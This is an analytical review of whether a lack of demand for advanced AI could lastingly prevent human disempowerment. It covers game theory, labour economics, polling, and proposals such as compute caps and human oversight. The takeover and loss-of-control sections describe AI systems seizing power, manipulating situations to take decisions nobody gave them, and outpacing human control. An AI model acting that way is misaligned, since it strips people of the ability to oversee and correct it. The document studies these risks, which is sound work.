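# Whether a lack of demand for advanced AI could lastingly prevent human disempowerment

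## What the claim is and what would have to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of the work by which people earn a living and run their institutions. Some researchers fear that people would then lose their say in what happens to them, either because AI systems seize power or because nobody needs human labour and judgement any more. One reply is that advanced AI depends on demand. Engineers design these systems, investors and governments pay for them, and all of them could decide not to. If they kept to that decision, the danger would never arise.

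The reply is mainly about superhuman AI, also called superintelligence or ASI, which means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant thinking. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by the research group AI Impacts, defines it less strictly, as a set of systems that together match people at virtually every task and substantially surpass them at some. Systems that met only this weaker definition could still replace a great many workers, so it is an open question whether AI has to be superhuman at all before people become dispensable.

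By autumn 2026 the decision was no longer hypothetical. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the tasks an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model completes half the time would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated its models as leading 26 per cent of its own AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make these ratings. Its competitor OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

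### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the reply runs as follows:

1. AI makes humans obsolete only if someone builds sufficiently advanced AI.
2. Someone builds it only if some actor able to do so wants it.
3. The actors able to build it could come not to want it.
4. They would go on not wanting it.

Under the first two claims, humans will not become obsolete if there is no demand for advanced AI. The other two claims are that this demand is absent and that it will stay absent. Demand here means the willingness of any actor able to build or fund advanced AI to do so, not just consumers' willingness to buy it. A government that wanted superhuman AI for its army would count, even if no private customer ever paid for a chatbot.

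One willing and capable actor is enough for superhuman AI to be built, so a lack of demand could prevent it only if all capable actors lacked that demand at once. If a hundred companies abstained but one determined government ministry went ahead, superhuman AI would still be built. The number of capable actors also grows whenever the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on (its "compute") become cheaper.

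The premise that nobody builds what nobody wants is nearly a truism, but people can build things by mistake. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. This person believes that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, and puts the chance that this model has reached it at 1 per cent. Calling the project off would badly damage the person's career, and the person does not value humanity's future enough more than that career for a 1 per cent risk to outweigh the damage, so the model is deployed. Demand for the next model could therefore produce a dangerous system that nobody wanted. The premise holds only if wanting a dangerous system includes wanting one that may turn out to be dangerous. To prevent disempowerment, a lack of demand must therefore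 extend to systems some way below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

AI Impacts also sets out the opposite argument, on its page about whether superhuman AI will come about. Human brains prove that matter can think at the human level, and nothing suggests that brains are near the limit of what is possible. Machines also have advantages over brains, such as speed. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock ticks about two billion times. Superhuman AI is therefore very probably feasible. It would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, its creators could keep a substantial part of that value, and people tend to make things that are feasible and highly rewarded. AI Impacts calls the inference that creators would be rewarded "relatively uncertain", because social or legal consequences might cancel the reward. Those who argue from lack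 of demand accept that superhuman AI is feasible and dispute only this inference.

Most arguments about AI risk do not address whether a lack of demand could keep advanced AI from being built. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) contains ten arguments. The most familiar starts from the premise that humans will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, adds that nobody will know how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and concludes that the systems will control the future. Another treats AI as a second species that will have the kind of power over humans that humans have over orangutans. A third holds that people will hand most decisions to AI because AI decides better, and will end up with as little real control as a child king among his advisers. These arguments describe what happens once the systems exist. *Counterarguments to the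 basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace, the list's main author, makes that condition explicit by beginning its summary of the standard case for existential risk ("x-risk") with the words "If superhuman AI systems are built". Someone can accept the rest of that case and still think the danger avoidable, because the systems might not be built.

The argument from multi-agent dynamics is that competition can push a group into an outcome every member dislikes, and that AI may make competition fiercer. Sensible people might therefore build advanced AI even if they would rather it did not exist. AI Impacts records the objection that nobody knows which way AI will affect the many competitive situations in the world.

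### Obsolescence and disempowerment

Obsolescence means that machines do what people do, but better or more cheaply, so institutions no longer need people. Human disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. One can occur without the other. Pensioners, for example, are no longer needed as workers but still vote. AI has to be built before it can cause either, so the opening premise is as true of disempowerment by AI as of obsolescence.

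*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) separates two kinds of power that the usual argument for AI disempowering people conflates. "Power over" someone is the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do, while "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. A party can gain "power to" without anyone losing, as when a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and the patients benefit too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek "power to", and it does not follow that people lose anything unless the AI systems get their resources by depriving people of them, or use them to gain control.

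Bales then distinguishes three losses. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. A basketball coach who drills a consenting team for its own good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Lasting disenfranchisement comes closest to disempowerment as defined above, though people could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there, and he leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

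An AI system has a motive to dominate people while it can use their labour or must fear their resistance. A system far beyond human ability would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them, so it would lose that motive, but it would also lose one motive for keeping people unharmed. If its goals were insatiable, it could still take the land and energy that people live on. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong if AI systems have insatiable goals, but he considers the existing arguments that they will speculative and the question unsettled. His paper deals only with AI systems that actively seize power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them step by step, which can happen even if the AI systems have no goals of their own.

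### What "lack of demand" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, which differ in what keeps the technology unbuilt.

Some technologies go unbuilt because nobody wants them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which engineers could presumably make but which is of no use to anybody. She also points out that people around the world eat hardly any sand, simply because they know that eating it is in almost no one's interest. Grace places AI in the same class if using it would very probably destroy the world.

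Restraint means not building a system that one could build and has some reason to build. Actors sometimes want the technology but hold back out of conscience, fear of disgrace, or an expectation that others will hold back too. Grace gives the example of the genetic manipulation of humans, which might make a country more competitive. Countries barely pursue it, even though, as far as she knows, they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

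Sometimes actors want a technology and others stop them from pursuing it. Grace recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Restraint can also turn into prevention quickly. Researchers had by custom refrained from editing the genes of babies, and when one in China broke that custom, he went to prison.

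People can do without enforcement only if nobody wants the technology. For example, no one has to guard a sandpit to stop adults from eating the sand, because adults don't want to eat it. People who restrain themselves still want the technology, so something has to outweigh that desire every day, in every capable actor. Scruples are enough for people who have them, but as soon as one actor lacks them, the others need a way to stop it. Such prevention is enforcement, and it lasts only as long as the enforcer's resolve.

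So it would be convenient if advanced AI were like sand. The trouble is that sand hurts the person who eats it, and at once. AI Impacts, in its page on incentives, imagines a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that the flow of money to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and minds. But one client's fee makes almost no difference, the saving is $9,900, and if everybody else is going to use the AI lawyer anyway then abstaining achieves even less. AI Impacts concludes that knowledge of the danger is unlikely to remove the incentive reliably. Grace is the main author of that page as well as of the essay about sand, and the two are consistent. Near-certain ruin for whoever switches the machine on would extinguish demand. A small, distant or widely shared risk would not, and that is the kind many experts have in mind: according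 to the AI Impacts list, the median member of the relevant expert groups often gives something like 5 per cent to human extinction or similar disempowerment. (The list adds that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.)

Demand might also vanish for only one kind of AI. In her paper on counterarguments, Grace describes a world where customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output in a known way, such as text into a picture. Ethical and safety worries reduce the desire for systems that try to bring about outcomes, and companies easily do without them. That future was possible in 2022, but judging by the day-long tasks that METR now measures, developers have instead pursued systems that try to bring about outcomes.

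### Two senses of "stable", and two games

An absence of demand would have to be stable, which can also mean two things. It is an equilibrium if no actor gains by departing from it alone, and it endures if it survives changes in costs, technology and government. If superhuman AI cost more than anyone could gain from it, universal abstention would be an equilibrium this year, but a steep fall in the price of computing could end it next year even if nobody's preferences changed. Endurance comes in degrees. Grace has been asked, as an objection, whether humanity is supposed to never build powerful AI and just wait for the sun to swallow the Earth. She thinks it is a bad habit to treat a halt that cannot last forever as if it would not last at all.

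Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the idea of equilibrium exact. Take two actors, A and B, who can each build or abstain. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented. In the prisoner's dilemma they are arranged like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
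| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by abstaining. A therefore builds whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the outcome where both abstain and get 3 each. A promise to abstain doesn't change this unless the player who breaks it loses more than the one point gained by building.

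In the stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, the 3s and the 4s change places:

| Stag hunt | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by abstaining if B abstains, and by building if B builds, so mutual abstention and mutual building are both equilibria. Mutual abstention is the better one, and it can hold without penalties if each actor is confident enough that the other will abstain. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B abstaining. Abstaining is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so A does better by abstaining when *p* is above one half. Because the wish to build depends on what an actor expects its rival to do, demand in a stag hunt can disappear, but it can also return quickly.

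In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that people too readily assume AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it alone builds superhuman AI, 60 per cent if its competitor gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, because doing so lowers the risk and puts the country in the lead if people survive. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which can easily outweigh the benefit of leading, depending on how much the country values it. Carlsmith also allows for payoffs under which going slow is the only rational choice for both, for instance if a second reckless project adds its own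 risk to that of the first.

He also describes an actor who fits neither table. A government or company that thinks the danger is imaginary will build regardless of what others do, and would not prefer a world in which everyone slowed down. Neither reassurance nor the offer of a treaty would sway it. One willing builder is enough, so demand would not lapse by itself if even one actor of this type had sufficient money and compute.

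Companies and states say they are racing, and they move fast, but this does not settle whether racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates the two questions. She pictures rival cities, each hauling a huge wooden horse through its own gates before the enemy can get one, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has little reason to haul in a horse just because its neighbours are doing so. If the racers have misjudged what the horses contain, better evidence might be enough to stop them. It would not be enough in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side already understands its payoffs and builds because of them.

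## How AI could make people dispensable, and whether it must be superhuman

The premise that AI makes people obsolete only if someone builds sufficiently advanced AI doesn't specify how advanced it must be. If only superhuman systems could make people obsolete, the world could prevent this by rejecting those systems and still use the rest. If cheap, mediocre systems could do it too, prevention would also require businesses to stop wanting products that many of them would gladly buy. Which of these is true depends on how AI would make people dispensable.

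### Takeover

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay urging governments to stop the most advanced AI, describes how a takeover could happen, with AI systems gaining control against people's will. Companies could train systems until they do AI research as well as human researchers. Those systems would help design better successors, which would speed up the research again, until the people who started the process could no longer control it. The resulting systems might work hundreds of times faster than people. More resources would probably be useful to them whatever their goals, and people could hardly stop systems whose plans they could neither understand nor predict.

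AI companies hope to stay in control by having each generation of AI align the next, or make it do what people want. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover may seem to work, but General Motors will serve the fern only if its executives and shareholders care about ferns. Aguirre concedes that the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics, and that a system built by quite different methods might be provably safe.

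AI systems need great capability to take over, because they have to defeat people trying to stop them. They don't need to be better than people at everything, but they would probably have to be better at planning, persuasion or hacking, or be very numerous and well coordinated. If nobody ever wanted superhuman AI, or anything close to it, this route to disempowerment would be mostly closed.

### Gradual disempowerment

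*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without people, so they have to keep them fed, trained and more or less willing. That dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it, but AI could end it.

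In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People earn money by producing things, and their spending then determines what firms produce. If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Firms would switch to AI because their rivals do, and a firm whose staff check every decision would be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI make decisions unchecked. Workers and employers, expecting this, would also invest less in human skills, which would make switching even more attractive.

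Wages might give no early warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The usual explanation is that when machine work is cheap, the remaining human tasks limit output, so people who do them earn more. Once too few tasks are left to occupy everyone, workers crowd into them and pay falls.

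A government that depends on taxing people's earnings needs those people to be healthy, educated and cooperative. Suppose it raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from people's work. A strike that stops half of that work for a year costs it 40 billion. If taxes on AI profits come to supply 95 billion and taxes on work only 5 billion, the same strike costs 2.5 billion. The strikers can still vote, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring their votes or weakening their voting power.

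Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income, tax people little, and use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. People in these states take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on citizens who have little say, so they illustrate disempowerment better than destitution. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a change in the source of government revenue, although Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police,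 courts and hospitals.

AI could also replace soldiers. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and they sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces under the government's control would not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it formed. Citizens could therefore lose the ability to threaten revolt at about the same time as the government stopped depending on their taxes.

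The last part of the account concerns culture. Ideas used to need human carriers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting now bring out the same personality in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

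Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy institution could correct a failing one can also spread the damage. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier rules, and automate further. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The tax on AI use has this drawback because it would raise money for citizens by shifting the government's source of revenue from their labour to machines.

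Researchers disagree about where the loop begins. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) begins with the economy, where people lose bargaining power and then political influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) begins with culture, arguing that it forms the values people use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that automated selection can radicalise politics and shift elections, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls the research on social media's harms inconclusive and contested.

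It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. They compare this to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, and that dependence on AI need not lead to this. For example, a comfortable population that could still switch the machines off and live with the consequences would not be permanently disempowered.

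*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. If a lack of demand stopped that progress while institutions still needed people for many tasks, people would keep some leverage. How early progress would have to stop depends on how good a machine must be before it replaces someone.

### A cheap machine can displace a better worker

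Suppose a worker costs an employer 40 dollars an hour, and an AI system costs 4 dollars an hour but does half as much work. The employer can then get an hour's worth of the worker's output from AI for 8 dollars, saving 32 dollars even though the system is worse than the worker. If employers can rent as many of these systems as they like at that price, they have no reason to pay a person more than 8 dollars an hour for this work.

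A system that costs *c* an hour and produces a fraction *q* of a worker's output undercuts any hourly wage above *c*/*q*. At 4 dollars an hour, it is cheaper than a 40-dollar worker as long as it is more than a tenth as productive. It can still be cheaper when a person has to check its work. If the system does an hour's worth of work for 8 dollars and someone earning 40 dollars an hour spends 15 minutes checking it, the total is 18 dollars, which is less than half the worker's wage.

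All this assumes that the system is slow but can do the whole job. An employer can make up for slowness by running more copies, but more copies don't help with a task the system can't do. If it can handle only half of the tasks in a job, people keep the other half and may even earn more for it. A machine can therefore be much slower than people and still displace them, as long as its abilities have no important gaps.

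*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less faithfully, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values even without autonomous AI, while people still hold the jobs.

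Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at everything can find work, because the better party's time is scarce and has more valuable uses. Suppose that only a limited number of the 4-dollar systems exist, and that each could earn 30 dollars an hour designing chips. Their owner will then charge at least 30 dollars an hour, so the equivalent of one human hour will cost at least 60 dollars, and the worker will keep the job at 40.

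The worker's protection comes entirely from the scarcity of machines. If manufacturers can supply more of them for 4 dollars an hour, they will do so until the rent falls to 4 dollars in every use, including chip design, and the wage cap returns to 8 dollars. The worker still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job. But if the machine's cost falls to 50 cents, the cap falls to 1 dollar, and comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that covers food and housing. The reply from comparative advantage fails altogether if training, supervising and waiting for a person costs more than the person's work adds.

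In a related reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a task is automated, its price drops and people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. People adapted to earlier machines this way. It works as long as new tasks for people appear faster than AI learns to do them, which was easier to count on when each machine did only one thing.

Formal models don't settle the question, and in two of them the conclusion doesn't follow from the equations. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), the human wage is

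*w*₁ = *β*₁ *A* *K*^*α* *L*₁^(*β*₁ − 1) *L*₂^*β*₂

where *K* is capital, *L*₁ is human labour, *L*₂ is AI labour, *A* is overall productivity, and the exponents measure how much each input matters. More AI labour raises this wage. The paper then supposes that firms replace people until *L*₁ approaches zero, and concludes that the wage approaches zero as well. But *β*₁ is normally less than 1, so the wage in this formula rises without limit as human labour becomes scarcer. The formula treats AI as a complement to people throughout, and so it can't represent replacement.

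*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) uses a more flexible formula and claims that the wage falls to zero as AI capital grows without limit. That doesn't follow either if the human workforce stays constant. A simple formula from the same family is *Y* = (√*L* + √*M*)², where *Y* is output, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines. With *L* fixed at 1, raising *M* from 1 to 10,000 lifts the wage from 2 to 101, while labour's share of output falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Workers get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The wage itself collapses only if machines can replace workers outright, as in the 8-dollar example.

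*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) models an economy in which congestion makes each extra unit of labour, human or artificial, add less output than the last. AI therefore displaces people completely only if its productivity advantage outweighs that effect. But if AI capital doesn't suffer from the same congestion, its owners gain control of the economy even though workers keep their jobs.

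### From losing work to losing control

People can lose their jobs without losing their say, as pensioners show. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) tries to show how control would go too:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. The systems will often be able to take further decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough at decisions to manipulate the situation.
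4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if the systems are merely cheaper or faster. That seems right for handing over decisions, since a company may prefer an adequate answer now to a better one next week, but it seems wrong for manipulation, which takes real skill.

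The main counterargument is that people already use software far superior to them and have not lost power to it. A navigation program makes hundreds of small choices on the way to the airport, but the driver chose the airport and will notice if the route ends somewhere else. Letting software choose the means is harmless as long as someone can still judge the result, but it becomes a problem when nobody can. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old with no adult allies inheriting a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire someone to run it, and can't tell from interviews or references which applicants are honest and which are only good at seeming honest. Even if people did lose power to AI, systems that cared about them might run things well.

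*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) connects jobs and survival more directly. People get what they want by being competent at things like earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If AI agents with different goals are better at all of this, people will lose resources and influence through these same activities, even if no AI sets out to kill anyone. Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable but still do well at political strategy. She allows that an AI that cared about people might leave them unemployed but safe, and that a hostile and very capable one might kill them while they still had jobs.

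Her argument is persuasive for AI that does everything better than people and pursues its own ends, but not for the 8-dollar machine. A system can do all the work of a payroll office without being able to win an election, and it may have no goals beyond the payroll. With such machines, unemployment threatens people's influence only by weakening their hold on employers and governments, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and laws and institutions have more time to respond.

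### The reply that people can stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically turns into power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, humans became powerful by using tools, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

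In their view, the way to prevent a takeover is to keep capable systems from acquiring power. Organisations can audit a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to what its task requires. They can also install a circuit breaker that halts the system if it crosses a safety threshold. Trust would grow in stages. If a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them from a shop as quickly as possible, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. More and more human work would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. This would take decades. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to benefit much from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings around it.

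In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discuss an experiment in which language models tried to talk people into donating a £20 bonus to charity, and object that people often give to charity of their own accord. So if an AI system raised far more in donations than human canvassers, that would not quite refute the prediction about persuasion, though it would count against their broader idea that human persuaders are already close to the limit.

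Other critics dispute the label "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. If that is compatible with AI being a normal technology, much of what AI Impacts fears is too.

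A deeper difficulty is that these methods of control are designed to catch errors, while in gradual disempowerment every system may do exactly what its owner asked, leaving no error to find. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. They point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they contrast cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and both companies and regulators did too little. They also concede that if a person has to approve every decision, either the person tends to approve without proper scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less careful rival.

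The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor list job losses, concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the serious risks of AI, but expect societies to survive them as they survived the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit and colleagues think this time may be different because nineteenth-century factory owners still needed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance also does not cover military AI or what comes after the world they describe.

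### Where a line would have to run

Aguirre would stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines by three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope; and intelligence, or competence at mental work. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not very capable, and an "oracle" may know a lot about everything but only answer questions. Aguirre would allow all of these, with varying degrees of care, and calls them Tool AI if people can reliably control them. He would not allow systems that have all three properties at or above the level of top human experts, because that combination makes a system hard to control and able to replace people wholesale.

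To prevent superintelligence, he proposes that governments cap the computation behind any model at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ operations a second when it runs. For AGI below that level, he relies on regulation and liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even without proof of fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers whose systems demonstrably lacked one of the properties would have a safe harbour from these rules.

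Aguirre admits that the line would be hard to maintain. Improving a system in one respect tends to improve it in the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Fixed caps on computation would also soon permit the systems they were meant to prevent, as those systems came to need less computation. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years.

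The caps do even less to keep AI from replacing people. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model of the GPT-4 generation needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text at human speed. A system running at the cap of 10²⁰ could therefore do the reading and writing of about 10,000 to 100,000 people, and the cap would not stop a company from running several such systems.

| Where the line runs | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
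|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Mostly closed, if the caps tighten as algorithms improve | Open, because cheaper and weaker systems can still replace people |
| No system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once (Aguirre) | Closed more firmly, if nobody can easily make an oracle autonomous | Narrower, though Tool AI and teams using it can still displace many workers |
| A person must approve important decisions | Narrower | Slower, until approval becomes a formality |
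| No AI that does a person's job more cheaply | Closed, apart from systems built for no job that people do | Closed through the economy, but still open through culture |

Aguirre's line would provide most of the protection against takeover that its supporters want. It would also help against gradual disempowerment, because a system that lacks autonomy or breadth leaves more for people to do. But he expects even Tool AI to be highly disruptive, and his answer to whether people could manage the disruption is a "clear...maybe". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains why a ban is so awkward as a response to gradual disempowerment. The initial hazard is AI with general capabilities, which people may welcome for its benefits, so much of the protection has to come later, from managing how society uses AI and making sure that people can still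 meet their needs.

Superhuman AI is necessary, or nearly so, for a takeover, but people could become dispensable without it. If demand were lacking only for superhuman systems, employers could still buy the 8-dollar machine. Lack of demand alone would prevent this only if employers turned down systems that save them 32 dollars an hour and individually endanger nobody.

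## Who wants advanced AI, and what they are paying for

An employer who rents the 8-dollar machine wants a cheaper payroll office, and a student who opens a chatbot wants help with an essay, but neither has asked for superhuman AI. If superhuman AI is built only because some capable actor wants it, it matters who that actor is and whether everyone else's ordinary purchases help pay for it.

### What people tell pollsters

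Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe. This much-quoted figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the survey alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

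The 64 per cent combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would accept it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. A convincing demonstration of safety could win over the second group. In answer to another question in the same survey, 64 per cent also favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

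In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claims that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted it as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent as "bought in" and another 16 per cent as ambiguous. The first group includes people content to leave development to normal business processes, and many people in both groups would presumably let the companies carry on.

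Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again at the end of September 2026, this time interviewing 1,000 registered voters. It found that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollsters defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The fall from 64 to 58 per cent is not evidence of a trend, because both the question and the population had changed.

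Questions about speed get similar numbers. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three per cent answered too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, which asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four per cent answered too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

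CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That counts against Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which supposes that the public would probably end AI development altogether if given a vote.

Outside the United States, opinion is similar. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, 45 to 51 per cent in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue. In Britain, a September poll by Opinium, reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use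 after 'doomsday' warnings*, found that 37 per cent wanted a pause on the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether.

Fewer polls ask what people would give up. *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, says that 53 per cent of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in exchange for safety. By contrast, IRTAFAX reports that nearly half of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Among these Trump voters, 44 per cent wanted a pause, but their support for one may depend on what other countries do.

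### What the same people use

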